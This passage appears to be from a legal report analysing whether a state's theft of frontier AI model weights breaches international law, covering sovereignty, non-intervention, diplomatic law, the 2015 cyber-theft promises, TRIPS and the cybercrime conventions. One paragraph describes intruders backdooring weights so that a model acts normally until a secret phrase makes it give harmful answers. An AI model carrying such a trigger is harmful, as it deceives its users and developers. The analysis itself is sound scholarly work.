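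An intelligence officer who travels to the victim state and copies the weights there has a weaker legal defence than one who copies them from home. Each state has the exclusive right to carry out the functions of a state on its own territory, and a foreign officer working there without permission infringes that right even without causing damage. The Royal Navy, for example, violated Albania's sovereignty by clearing mines from its waters, even though this, if anything, made them safer. Wheatley, in *Election Hacking, the Rule of Sovereignty, and Deductive Reasoning*, accepts that sovereignty forbids cyber operations by agents physically present in the victim state, but concludes that it forbids remote operations only if they usurp a governmental function, such as policing.

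The manual's experts "were incapable of achieving consensus" on whether remote espionage becomes unlawful when its consequences are severe enough, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *A Reference for Cyber Operations*. A minority argued that it does. Copying a state's nuclear launch codes, for example, would leave every computer working but might harm the state's security more than wrecking a few servers. The opposing argument is that Rule 32 concerns how the spying is done, so if a state may lawfully read a file from abroad, it may do so however important the file is.

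The severity argument would help the victim state in the running case, but it would be hard to apply because a lawyer would have to judge how serious the theft was before anyone knew what the acting state could do with its copy, or how soon a better open model would make the copy worthless.

### The view that any intrusion is unlawful

The African Union, which has 55 members, holds that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful. Its *Common African Position on the Application of International Law* (2024), which its Peace and Security Council adopted unanimously on January 29, 2024, expressly rejects any requirement that the access cause a minimum level of harm. Only France, Iran and Switzerland had taken this view before, according to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller in *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in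 Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2024). The Union argued that a right to intrude harmlessly would in practice belong to the most powerful states, because the others lack the means to use it.

Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, gives the best legal argument that a cyber intrusion can violate sovereignty without causing damage. The general rule against violating another state's territory is much older than computers and has never required damage. In the Lotus case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another's territory without a rule permitting it. An aircraft that flies over a country without permission violates its sovereignty even if it harms nothing. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023, American officials called it "a clear violation of our sovereignty"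 without claiming that it had damaged anything. Foreign police also violate a country's sovereignty if they investigate a crime there without its government's consent. Anyone who argues that the rule requires damage when computers are involved must therefore show that states have created that requirement, and Terry thinks this is impossible because so many states oppose it.

Sceptics argue that the victim state would have to prove that a rule against remote intrusion exists, because the Lotus judgment also says that restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. Goldsmith and Loomis, in *“Defend Forward” and Sovereignty*, find that years of debate have produced no concrete rules on cross-border cyber operations. They consider the *Tallinn Manual*'s method, which derives a rule from the general principle of sovereignty, too unorthodox to show what the law is.

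Both arguments assume an answer to whether a state exercises power on foreign territory when its officers send commands to a computer there, so neither side can win by assigning the burden of proof. The balloon was physically in American airspace, and a 1944 treaty gives each state exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. In a remote intrusion, the officers and their equipment stay in their own country. Terry replies that the copying happens on the server, wherever the officers are. He adds that the local police would often need a court order to obtain the same data, which suggests that collecting it is a governmental act.

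The reply about location is fair, but the need for a court order proves little. A criminal who hacks the developer also takes data that the police could obtain only with a court order, and nobody would say that the criminal had exercised governmental power. The comparison with foreign police works better when the intruder is gathering evidence for a prosecution, which the law reserves to the local authorities, than when a state copies a model to run it.

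It is also unclear how many states hold the pure view. France, which supporters usually cite first, wrote in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems "may constitute, at the least, a breach of sovereignty", and "may" leaves room for exceptions. Heller counts Switzerland as a supporter, but CCDCOE lists it among the states that partly follow the *Tallinn Manual*. Terry adds China and Russia because both objected to an article of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime that sometimes allows one state to access data in another without that state's consent. Their objection to a treaty on criminal investigations is weak evidence of their views on espionage, which both practise on a large scale.

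That leaves the African Union's declaration as by far the strongest evidence for the pure view. It is detailed and unambiguous, though all 55 states share a single text. Heller openly accepts the view's main consequence, that cyber espionage across borders is unlawful. A state that rarely spies abroad can therefore adopt the view more easily than one whose intelligence service enters foreign networks every day.

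### The view that an intrusion must cause harm

Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have expressly endorsed the *Tallinn Manual*'s criteria, and Japan takes a similar position, according to Kurosaki. They accept sovereignty as a binding rule but require damage, loss of function or interference with inherently governmental functions, such as holding elections or collecting taxes, for a breach.

CCDCOE applies these criteria to a hypothetical theft in which a military unit spends several months inside a foreign ministry's servers and copies more than 10 gigabytes of data. CCDCOE finds no interference with governmental functions, even though the victim is a government department, because the intruders "merely copied" the data and the services kept working. The argument for interference is weaker when the victim is a private developer whose servers keep running.

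The best argument for a threshold is that it matches what states do and tolerate. Intelligence services constantly enter foreign computers. If every entry were a wrongful act, most states with a capable service would be permanently in breach, and each could claim a right to countermeasures against the others over trivial probing. The United States has also argued, in a 2021 statement reproduced by CCDCOE, that the internet's design "may lead to some encroachment on other sovereign jurisdictions". A threshold also leaves states freer to defend themselves. Kurosaki notes that Japan relies on it for a new programme that lets officials enter foreign servers to neutralise attacks.

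The drawback of these criteria is that they measure harm to computers and public services, which the most damaging thefts may not cause. Crashing a minor government website for an afternoon might violate sovereignty, while copying a $2 billion model would not.

States that have published or updated positions since the African Union's declaration have not clearly moved towards its view. New Zealand updated its position in June 2025, but the main changes listed in MFAT's *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (2025) concern other subjects. According to a text held by the Cyber Policy Portal, New Zealand objects to "significant harmful effects" on a state's territory and counts "pure espionage activity" among the intrusions that are not wrongful. In its 2026 position, the Government of Slovenia holds that sovereignty protects private as well as public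 infrastructure, but it looks for damage, loss of function or interference with governmental functions, and for an intention to cause that harm.

Thailand and South Korea also published positions in 2025, which CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025) summarises. Thailand holds that sovereignty applies in full to cyberspace and that an operation can be wrongful without amounting to force. South Korea describes its view as close to Thailand's. Neither summary gives a threshold for a breach of sovereignty, so the victim state could not safely count on either government's support.

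By early 2026, 17 of NATO's 32 members had published individual positions on the law of cyber operations. Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu of CCDCOE surveyed these positions and a joint European Union declaration that covers ten more allies. According to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, they found that most allies would probably treat substantial harm as a breach of sovereignty and negligible effects as no breach, and would assess anything in between case by case. Stealing model weights is hard to place on this scale because it has negligible effects on the computer but may greatly affect the victim state's security.

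The next edition of the *Tallinn Manual* may revisit the threshold at which an operation violates sovereignty. A workshop report from the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) describes extensive discussion of this question and a plan to ask governments for comments. The ministry stressed that the new edition would be an academic work and not law. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also expresses only its experts' opinions, so a new edition would help the victim state mainly if governments adopted what it said.

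### When the victim has to shut its systems down

Austria's position, published in April 2024, might extend the effects-based view to cover a silent theft. Kurosaki cites Austria as having extended sovereignty to industrial cyber espionage, but Austria wrote only that cyber espionage within a state's territory, including against corporations, "may also violate the state's sovereignty", without specifying when (text reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*). The sentence begins with "Similarly" and follows one about temporary losses of function, so Austria may have meant only espionage that has a similar effect. "Within a state's territory" might also refer to where the spy is, which would exclude remote intrusion.

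Austria's example is more useful to the victim state. A foreign ministry discovers spies in its internal communication system, which it has to shut down completely and temporarily replace while it cleans the original. Austria says the spying operation would violate sovereignty. The spies broke nothing themselves, but Austria counts the shutdown as a consequence of the spying because their presence made it necessary.

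Suppose the developer in the running case discovers the intruders on day 18 and takes its model offline for three days to rebuild the servers. On Austria's reasoning, the victim state could cite the three days' loss of function. This argument is weaker for a company than for a ministry, unless the government depends on the model or the state treats the developer's servers as critical infrastructure. The developer would also need to show that the shutdown was necessary, not just a precaution, because otherwise a victim could turn lawful spying into a wrongful act by switching off its own computers.

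Slovenia's test would probably exclude the argument, because a spy who hopes that nobody will notice the theft does not intend to cause a shutdown. Even Austria's approach has the odd result that a careless thief whom the developer catches would violate sovereignty, while a skilful one might not. The victim state should still record every hour of downtime and why it was necessary, since this may be its only evidence of an effect on the developer's computers.

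### The British and American positions

The United Kingdom has gone further than the effects-based states. In a 2018 speech, its attorney general denied that the principle of sovereignty prohibits any cyber activity beyond what the ban on intervention already covers. On this view, sovereignty is the basis for other rules, such as non-intervention, but is not itself a rule that a cyber operation can breach. Corn and Taylor (2017), in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*, also treat sovereignty as a principle and count espionage among the traditional state activities that have moved online. They argue that the judgments usually cited as evidence of a sovereignty rule involved a substantial military presence or control of territory, which is very different from reading files on a distant server.

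This is a reasonable objection to stretching old cases, but the British view has few supporters. France, Germany and Canada have explicitly rejected it. Terry notes that when NATO described sovereignty as a rule in its 2020 doctrine on cyber operations, the United Kingdom entered a reservation. But Wheatley points out that UN experts confirmed in 2021 that the rule against intervention applies to cyber operations and did not confirm a rule of sovereignty. They referred more vaguely to "norms and principles that flow from sovereignty".

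The United States has avoided taking a clear position on when remote operations breach sovereignty. In the lecture *International Law and Cyberspace* (2024), Visek, then the State Department's acting legal adviser, recalled the American view that remote operations on another state's territory are not a "per se violation" of international law. The government has added that some operations below the level of force or intervention might be unlawful, without specifying which. Heller reads this as support for the effects-based view, while Kurosaki sees a deliberate refusal to commit.

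The American position on espionage is clearer. In 2020 Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's chief lawyer, said that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involves "some degree of physical or virtual intrusion into foreign territory". He also argued that, because many governments have stayed silent about publicly known intrusions, we can't conclude that states have agreed on a general ban on them. If the United States were the victim in the running case, the acting state's lawyers would cite Ney's statement in its defense.

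They would also cite the American reaction to the theft of background-check records from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). American officials suspected China. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", as quoted by The Dispatch. He added that the United States would have done the same if it could. Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA and the NSA, said he "would not have thought twice" about taking equivalent Chinese records, as quoted in Limn's *Hacks, Leaks, and Breaches*.

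These remarks were not formal legal statements, and other officials said the theft could not go unanswered. But the remarks fit a pattern. When Russian intelligence got into unclassified email at the White House, State Department and Defense Department in 2014 and 2015, the Obama administration treated it as ordinary espionage and did not retaliate. RAND, an American research institute, later studied five cases of Russian and Chinese espionage, including the OPM theft. According to Hoaxlines' *Case Studies in Response Options to Cyber Incidents Affecting US Government Networks*, RAND found that policymakers often saw little to do beyond improving their defences, because the United States "does it too".

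States often spy on diplomatic correspondence, but CCDCOE notes that the victims regularly condemn it and the perpetrators offer no legal justification, so the correspondence remains legally protected. By contrast, after the OPM theft, two prominent intelligence figures said publicly that they would have done the same, which weakens any claim that the United States thought China had broken a rule. Terry argues in *Don't Do as I Do* that the theft violated American sovereignty because the records were almost certainly on servers in the United States. That conclusion follows from the pure view, but the American reaction gives it little support.

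### Whether model weights expose a gap in the law

Kurosaki argues that frontier models have made the British and American positions hard to sustain. Both governments resisted a strict rule of sovereignty so that their own intelligence services could enter foreign networks. Foreign services now want to copy AI systems held in Britain and the United States, and the same legal position leaves those systems unprotected. States that find a breach of sovereignty only where there are harmful effects face the same problem.

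Kurosaki is right about the gap in the law, since a theft that leaves the servers working doesn't meet the effects-based criteria for a breach of sovereignty. The test for the British alternative, unlawful intervention, is even harder to meet. But the gap is as old as remote espionage, as Kurosaki acknowledges, and governments have accepted it despite losing very valuable secrets. He therefore needs to explain why model weights differ from the records stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

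His reason is that the records revealed information about American capability, while weights are the capability itself. However, the original model keeps working, so the victim state loses only its position as the sole holder. That loss can be serious, but existing law does not clearly entitle a state to remain the only one with a technology. In the 1940s, Soviet agents passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first nuclear test in 1949. Britain and the United States prosecuted the spies. Espionage has therefore ended a state's exclusive hold on a capability before, even if a model is easier to put to use than a bomb design.

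Kurosaki's argument is stronger when he relies on an intermediate threshold favored by some scholars, under which an intrusion violates sovereignty if it causes more than minimal harm of any kind, not only harm to computers. He reasonably argues that a state that has placed export controls on model weights has at least shown that it does not regard their loss as trivial. But few governments have adopted such a threshold, and New Zealand, whose reference to "significant harmful effects" comes close, exempts pure espionage.

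He also reads implicit claims that stealing weights is wrongful into the export controls, a June 2026 American executive order on AI security, and the Pax Silica declaration, a multinational pledge to protect sensitive technology. This goes too far, because a government can protect a secret that matters to it without believing that other states have a legal duty to leave it alone. The United States, for example, has classified military documents for decades while maintaining that international law does not prohibit espionage.

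Governments have also passed up chances to say openly that stealing weights violates sovereignty. Kurosaki notes that the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning about frontier AI in June 2026 that did not mention the legal basis for responding to attacks on AI systems. One sentence making the sovereignty claim would have been much better evidence of their legal position than an export regulation.

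Kurosaki describes the pure view as the emerging customary rule. The African Union's declaration gives this some support, but the practice of specially affected states is particularly important. For model weights, these include the few states where companies develop leading models, above all the United States and China, which also run some of the largest espionage programmes. A clear change in the American position would therefore matter a great deal, but it would also give other states grounds to call the NSA's own intrusions unlawful, so Washington may prefer to leave the gap open.

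The case for a breach of sovereignty is stronger if the thief also changed the original weights. For example, intruders might alter them so that the model behaves normally until it receives a secret phrase, then gives harmful answers. Kurosaki grants that a lawyer could call the model impaired from the moment of the change, even though the fault might stay hidden for months or years. The victim state's investigators should therefore check the original for tampering, though they will find none if the thief only copied the file.

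### Non-intervention and the problem of coercion

If the victim state cannot rely on sovereignty, it can turn to the rule against intervention, which all the main camps accept. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice described a prohibited intervention as one that uses coercion over matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Deciding who may have access to a powerful AI model could well be such a matter, but coercion is much harder to show.

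Austria defines coercion as compelling a state to change its behaviour against its will. A secret theft does not meet this definition, because the victim government does not know about it and so does not change its behaviour. The CCDCOE concludes that copying a foreign ministry's data merely to gather information is not coercive. The same reasoning applies to copying a model to use it.

The victim state's best reply is that its government had decided the acting state must not have these weights, and the theft deprived it of control over that decision. The Government of Slovenia partly supports this by describing coercive means as those that deprive a state of the ability to control, decide upon or govern inherently governmental matters. But it adds that the intervention should aim to change the target's behaviour. The victim government remains free to keep its export policy after the theft,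 though the policy failed in this case. If defeating a policy were enough to make an act a prohibited intervention, every smuggler working for a state would be carrying one out.

Terry argues that intervention need not always involve coercion. He points out that the Court in Nicaragua said it was defining only the aspects of the rule relevant to that case, which concerned support for armed rebels. UN declarations from 1965 and 1970 also condemn intervention in broader terms. The argument was defensible in 2018, but many states, including Austria and Slovenia, have since published positions that treat coercion as essential, so it would be hard to win with now.

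The theft could later become part of an intervention. If the acting state threatened to publish the weights unless the victim state lifted sanctions, it would be pressuring the victim state over a decision that state is entitled to make freely. Publishing the weights without a demand would be a harder case. It might force the victim government to change its security policy quickly, but the government would have to show that the acting state intended to force that change and not simply to cause trouble.

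### Spying from an embassy

An embassy gives an intelligence service a protected building near its target and officers whom the local police cannot arrest. Using an embassy for the theft also brings it under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a 1961 treaty that nearly every state has joined. Article 3 allows diplomats to gather information about the host country "by all lawful means". Article 41 requires them to respect the host country's laws and forbids using the embassy in ways incompatible with its functions.

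The victim state's criminal law cannot by itself make a remote intrusion internationally wrongful, but it matters when an officer with diplomatic status recruits the developer's employee or an embassy houses the equipment used to break into the developer's network. A diplomat who helps steal trade secrets breaks local law, which Article 41 requires diplomats to respect. The victim state can rely on this breach without settling the dispute over sovereignty in cyberspace. It might also argue that the operation violates its territorial sovereignty, since Terry counts spying from an embassy among the clear violations.

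The treaty limits what the victim state can do about it. The police may not enter the embassy without permission, and the officer is immune from prosecution. The victim state also may not search the embassy's computers for the stolen file, because the treaty makes a mission's archives and documents inviolable wherever they are. It may declare the officer *persona non grata* without giving reasons, and the acting state must then recall them. When Iran accused American diplomats of spying after the seizure of the embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice held in 1980 that diplomatic law already lets a state respond to such abuse by expelling the diplomats or, in the extreme case, breaking off relations.

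### Whose sovereignty the theft violates

In the three variants where a state steals the weights, the answers depend on the adviser's view of sovereignty. The table assumes that nobody worked from an embassy, the servers kept running, and the acting state made no threats.

| View | Remote intrusion | Recruited employee | Data centre abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is unlawful | Violates the victim state's sovereignty | Violates the victim state's sovereignty | Violates the host state's sovereignty |
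| Remote access is unlawful only if it causes harm | Probably no violation | Probably violates the victim state's sovereignty | Probably no violation |
| United Kingdom: no separate rule for cyber activity | No violation | Unclear | No violation |
| United States: uncommitted | Probably no violation | Probably no violation if it counts as espionage | Probably no violation |

The victim state's claim is strongest when the acting state recruits one of the developer's employees. If intelligence officers enter the country to meet her, they are doing a foreign state's work on the victim state's territory. If they recruit and instruct her online, nobody crosses the border, but the law treats her copying as the acting state's own conduct, and she does it inside the victim state. Most experts who think harmless remote operations don't violate sovereignty would probably find a violation in either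 case. Her permission to use the servers makes no difference, because the developer did not give it to the acting state.

Even then, the claim is uncertain. The minority of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts who accept an exception for espionage might apply it here, and Ney's remark about physical intrusion supports the same conclusion. In its statements, the United Kingdom denies that cyber activity has a special rule, but it doesn't say how it would classify a spy who copies a file in person. Governments usually arrest or expel human spies, which they can do without claiming that international law prohibits the spying.

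When the weights are in a data centre abroad, the victim state bears the loss but probably has no claim based on its own sovereignty. The African Union's rule protects infrastructure on a state's territory, and the data centre is on the host state's territory, whatever the developer's nationality. If the acting state sent officers into the data centre, it probably violated the host state's sovereignty under the effects-based view as well.

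Terry warns that a sovereignty claim may fail when nobody can tell where the data was at the time of the theft, which is common with email and cloud storage. A developer should find the location easier to establish, because it needs to know which data centres hold its weights. If it keeps copies in several countries, the relevant copy is the one the thief read, so which state has a claim may depend on the access logs. Austria's view is that data crossing a network without disrupting it does not violate sovereignty, so the countries that the 2 terabytes merely passed through would have no claim.

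These rules give the acting state a reason to steal a copy of the weights stored in a country that recognises a breach of sovereignty only when there are harmful effects, or in one whose government would rather not complain. The host state may value its trade with the acting state more than a foreign company's file, and the victim state cannot complain of a breach of sovereignty on the host's behalf. If the host government secretly agreed to let the acting state's officers into the data centre, its sovereignty was not violated. The victim state would then have to rely on a promise that the host had broken, such as an agreement between them to protect the servers.

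## Promises and treaties against stealing commercial secrets

A sovereignty claim depends on where the servers are and what the intruder did to them. Governments have also promised not to steal commercial secrets, wherever a company stores them. The best-known promises date from 2015, when China and then the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, endorsed the distinction the United States had long drawn between spying for national security and stealing trade secrets to give companies a competitive advantage.

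### The American line

The United States accepts that states spy for national security but condemns spying to help companies. A directive from the White House (2014) allows American intelligence agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect the security of the United States or its allies, not to give American companies a competitive advantage. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022) repeats the restriction for signals intelligence, which includes intercepted communications.

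Goldsmith (2015) explains in *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage* that the restriction is narrow. American agencies may steal a foreign company's trade secrets and show them to officials, but they may not steal secrets for American companies, or pass secrets to them, to make those companies more competitive. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, said in 2000 that the United States targeted foreign companies in three main areas: sanctions, bribery and dual-use technologies. Frontier models are dual-use because they have both civilian and military applications.

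Goldsmith thinks the line mainly serves American interests, because American companies lead in most technologies and so would gain little from stolen secrets and have a lot to lose. In another article, he writes that he has never seen a justification that would convince people outside the United States. In FPF's *Peter Swire on Economic Espionage*, the privacy scholar Peter Swire justifies the line on the grounds that protecting trade secrets encourages companies to invest in new technology. This justification fits the line fairly well, because a developer loses customers to a rival that has its model, but not to an intelligence service that keeps the model to itself.

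### What China and the G20 agreed

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement on cyber theft on September 25, 2015, during Xi's state visit. According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the use of hacking to steal intellectual property, which the text defines broadly enough to cover trade secrets and other information that companies keep confidential. But the agreement applies only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

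Two months later, in Antalya, Turkey, the leaders of the G20 (2015) affirmed that "no country should conduct or support" such theft. They used almost the same words as the fact sheet and required the same intent, but changed "will" to "should" and left out "knowingly".

Xi described the agreement more broadly at the press conference. Through an interpreter, he said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property, and he did not mention a motive (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Taken literally, his statement would cover theft by an intelligence service for its own use. He was probably just summarizing the agreement loosely, since Obama had already described it as covering theft "for commercial advantage".

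Model weights easily count as trade secrets, and the promises don't depend on where the servers are, so they cover theft from a data centre abroad as well as from one in the victim state. They less clearly cover theft by a recruited employee. Rascoff notes that the agreement between the United States and China bars only "cyber-enabled" espionage. Sending the weights out over the network is cyber-enabled theft, but if the employee carries them out on a disk, the acting state could argue that the theft wasn't cyber-enabled.

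In the private company variant, whether the government broke its promise depends on what counts as "support". According to Obama, Xi said he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people. Obama accepted this, but wanted both governments to take such theft seriously when they learned of it and to cooperate in enforcing the law. A government that knows of the company's theft and does nothing about it falls short of what Obama asked for, but it has probably not "supported" the theft unless it also helped, for example with money or computers.

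### Why the promises are not treaties

An agreement between states is a treaty if they intend international law to govern it, whatever they call it. In Qatar v. Bahrain (1994), the International Court of Justice held that minutes of a meeting, signed by foreign ministers, were a binding agreement. A press announcement could therefore be a treaty in principle, but this one probably was not. Obama called the agreement a "common understanding" and said that the rules in this area "are not well developed". He hoped that states would start to develop some that were "enforceable and clear", which suggests that he did not think he had just agreed to one. The G20 used even weaker language, saying only what states "should" do.

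The victim state might argue instead that Xi's public promise alone bound China. In the Nuclear Tests cases (1974), the Court held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But in a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali (1986), it held that Mali was not bound by a remark its president made to journalists, partly because the two states could have made a formal agreement. The same reasoning could apply to Xi's promise, since the United States and China could also have made a formal agreement.

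Breaking a political promise does not give other states a legal claim, though they may protest, impose lawful sanctions or abandon their own commitments. Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, suggests that Xi may have seen the understanding as a personal one that ended when Obama left office. A treaty would have bound China regardless of who was US president. The United States has since accused China of breaching the understanding, and how much theft it prevented is disputed.

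### One file on both sides of the line

The American distinction works best for information with one obvious use, such as a company's price list. A frontier model is at once a commercial product, a research tool and a military asset. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, discusses the theft of a private company's model but treats the stolen model's military uses as the main danger.

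American policy also treats models as both strategic assets and intellectual property. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the executive order of June 2026 presents AI as a "strategic asset". Sidley's *Cyber Strategy at the AI Frontier* (2026) quotes the same order on protecting intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Both descriptions are accurate, but a state that steals a model can use the first to argue that it took a strategic asset for strategic reasons.

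Obama and Xi never explained where the line falls between national security and commercial gain. Burke suggests that Chinese leaders may sincerely regard the theft of dual-use technology as a national security matter. He adds that the first Trump administration blurred the line further by treating economic security as part of national security, which gave China another argument for doing the same.

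In the running case, the acting state's intelligence service might use the model to find software flaws and sort intercepted messages, without giving any company a copy of the weights. The theft would then not break the 2015 promises, because the required intent would be missing, even though the developer would have lost control of a trade secret that cost $2 billion to make. If the United States were the victim, it would be complaining about something its own rules allow its agencies to do to foreign companies. Malawer, in *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage*, concedes that the NSA's intrusion into the Chinese telecoms company Huawei weakens American complaints, though he expects Washington to answer that it acted for national security and gave no commercial information to American companies.

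The service might give the file to a national AI company, which then sells access to a model it never paid to train. This would be very close to the theft that the promises describe. But the company may also supply the acting state's armed forces, and the state may say that it stole the model for them. The agreed wording does not specify whether commercial advantage must be the main purpose of the theft or only one of them. The better reading favours the victim state: commercial advantage need only be one purpose, because nothing in the text requires a single motive. However, a court is unlikely to rule on the question.

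The company might also get the file much later, which would raise the same kind of timing problem as the prosecution of Linwei Ding. If the service stole the model for its own use and a minister decided six months afterwards to help the company, the theft did not have the forbidden purpose. The victim state would therefore look for contact between the company and the service before the theft, and it might well find some. Baker (2025), in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?*, argues from experience as the NSA's top lawyer that spies cannot produce useful commercial intelligence unless companies keep explaining what they need. A list of technical requests from the company, dated before the intrusion, would be strong evidence of intent.

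### Trade and intellectual property treaties

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, binds its members, including the United States, China and Russia. Article 39 requires them to let companies prevent others from acquiring or using their secret information dishonestly. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and the company must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Unpublished weights meet the first two conditions, but a developer with poor security might not meet the third.

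Article 39 builds on Article 10bis of the Paris Convention, a much older treaty on industrial property. Article 10bis obliges states to protect one another's nationals against unfair competition, which it defines as any "act of competition" contrary to honest business practices. It fits the first version of the running case badly because the intelligence service, unlike the national AI company, does not compete with the developer.

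Both articles also concern the protection a state gives through its own laws and courts. Fidler (2013), in *Economic Cyber Espionage and International Law*, argues that WTO duties generally apply only within a member's territory. A government might breach these duties if it stole secrets from a foreign company operating in its own country. But states are mostly worried about remote theft from companies abroad, which the duties don't seem to cover.

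Malawer argues that a government breaches Article 3 of TRIPS if it steals from foreign companies for the benefit of domestic ones, wherever the theft happens. Article 3 requires a member to protect foreigners' intellectual property no less favourably than that of its own nationals, and in his view such theft treats the foreign companies worse. This stretches Article 3 too far. The article deals with matters such as who can obtain intellectual property rights and enforce them, and a developer whose weights are stolen can still do both in the courts of the state that stole them, on the same terms as a local company. Malawer's reading would also have the odd result that a state could comply by stealing from its own companies too. CCDCOE finds no international consensus that TRIPS protects trade secrets against foreign espionage.

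A 2025 arbitration award gives the victim state a better argument than either writer had. Chinese courts had barred owners of certain patents from pursuing lawsuits abroad, and the European Union complained. The arbitrators held that WTO members must not frustrate the protection other members give intellectual property in their own territories. The victim state could say that stealing a trade secret frustrates its protection more thoroughly than blocking a lawsuit does. The acting state would answer that the award concerned court orders that stopped owners from using their rights, while the theft left the victim's laws and courts working as before. The award did not involve spying, so a panel would have to extend it considerably to cover theft of model weights.

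The safest claim under TRIPS concerns what happens after the theft. TRIPS requires members to provide fair civil court procedures for enforcing the rights it covers, so the developer should be able to sue the national AI company in the acting state if the company uses weights that it knows to be stolen. If the courts there refuse to hear the case because the company is important to the government, the acting state has probably breached TRIPS inside its own territory. The same claim is available against the private company in the fourth variant. The victim state has to prove that the company has the weights, but not who ordered the intrusion.

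### The security exception

The state behind the theft might then rely on Article 73 of TRIPS, which lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". Malawer wrote in 2015 that no WTO case had involved the security exception and that China could hardly use it to excuse commercial theft. WTO panels have since interpreted the exception, most relevantly in Saudi Arabia – IPRs (2020).

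The case arose after Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar in 2017. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ was copying the sports channels of beIN, a Qatari company. Saudi Arabia had prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers and had not applied criminal procedures to beoutQ. The panel found that both breached TRIPS. It then asked whether there was an emergency, whether Saudi Arabia had identified its essential security interests clearly enough, and whether each measure had a plausible connection to those interests. Saudi Arabia met the first two requirements. On the third, the panel accepted the obstacles to hiring lawyers as part of a policy of ending all contact with Qatar, but it found no plausible connection between Saudi security and the failure to apply criminal procedures to beoutQ.

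The ruling helps the victim state when the weights go to a company. If the acting state refused to hear the developer's lawsuit so that a national company could keep selling the stolen model, the refusal would resemble the protection of beoutQ, and ordinary rivalry between states is not an emergency. However, if the two states had already broken off relations and the acting state used the model only for defence, it could easily show a connection with its security. The panel's report also has limited authority because Saudi Arabia appealed when the WTO's Appellate Body had too few members to hear the case, and Qatar later ended the dispute without seeking the report's adoption.

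The United States would be in an awkward position as a complainant because it has long maintained that each state decides for itself whether the security exception applies, and the accused state could cite this view in its defense. Bringing the case might also force the United States to reveal how its intelligence agencies traced the stolen file, a problem Fidler raised. Malawer replies that WTO rules require consultations before litigation, and that states have settled many disputes at that stage. A complaint might therefore be useful even if the victim state would rather not argue it before a panel.

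### The 2020 trade agreement between the United States and China

The trade agreement that the United States and China signed in January 2020 is a binding treaty with a section on trade secrets. China agreed to make all natural and legal persons potentially liable for misappropriating them, to list "electronic intrusions" among the prohibited acts, and to stop requiring proof of actual losses before opening a criminal investigation. The last change matters for model weights because a developer whose weights were copied still has the model, and may find it hard to show a loss before an investigation begins.

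These obligations also concern domestic law. The agreement does not bar either government's intelligence services from stealing secrets, although the two governments agreed on wording for such a promise in 2015. If China did not let an American developer take legal action against a Chinese company over stolen weights, the United States could complain under the agreement. If Chinese intelligence officers took the weights and kept them, the trade-secret section would probably not help.

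The agreement also has no independent tribunal. Officials discuss a complaint at progressively higher levels, and if they fail to agree, the complaining government may suspend an obligation or take another proportionate measure. If the other government thinks this was done in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the agreement.

### Cybercrime conventions

The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its parties to criminalize accessing a computer "without right" and to help one another investigate. The United States, Japan and most European countries have joined, but China and Russia have not. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, imposes similar duties and takes effect once 40 states have ratified it. China and Russia were among the states that signed it in October 2025.

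A treaty that requires a state to punish hackers does not necessarily forbid the state itself to hack. The International Court of Justice has ruled both ways on similar questions. In 2007 it held that states that promise to prevent and punish genocide also promise not to commit it. In 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, it held that a convention requiring states to suppress the financing of terrorism does not cover financing by a state. The cybercrime conventions are much more like the terrorism financing convention, since they deal mainly with criminal offences, evidence and extradition. The Budapest Convention's offences also cover only acts committed "without right". According to its official commentary, this phrase leaves room for conduct under lawful government authority, including to protect national security. A hacking state's officers would presumably have such authority under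 their own law.

The UN convention requires parties to carry out their obligations in a way that respects sovereign equality and non-intervention. The victim state might argue that this bans intrusions, but the Court rejected a similar argument in 2018, in a case between Equatorial Guinea and France about a convention on organised crime. It held that such a clause governs how states perform their treaty duties and does not make every customary rule protecting sovereignty part of the treaty.

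Legal assistance works poorly when the state asked for help is also the suspect. For this reason, Fidler expected the legal assistance treaty between the United States and China to be of little use. Both cybercrime conventions also let a state refuse a request that it thinks would harm its security. The conventions are more useful with third countries. If the developer's weights were stored in a data centre abroad, or passed through rented servers in several countries, the victim state could ask those governments to preserve the logs before the operators delete them.

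A state can also breach the conventions when a private company carries out the theft. If the acting state refuses to extradite the company's hackers only because they are its nationals, it must refer the case to its own prosecutors when the victim state asks. Shielding the hackers from any investigation would break that obligation, provided both states have joined the same convention and it is in force.

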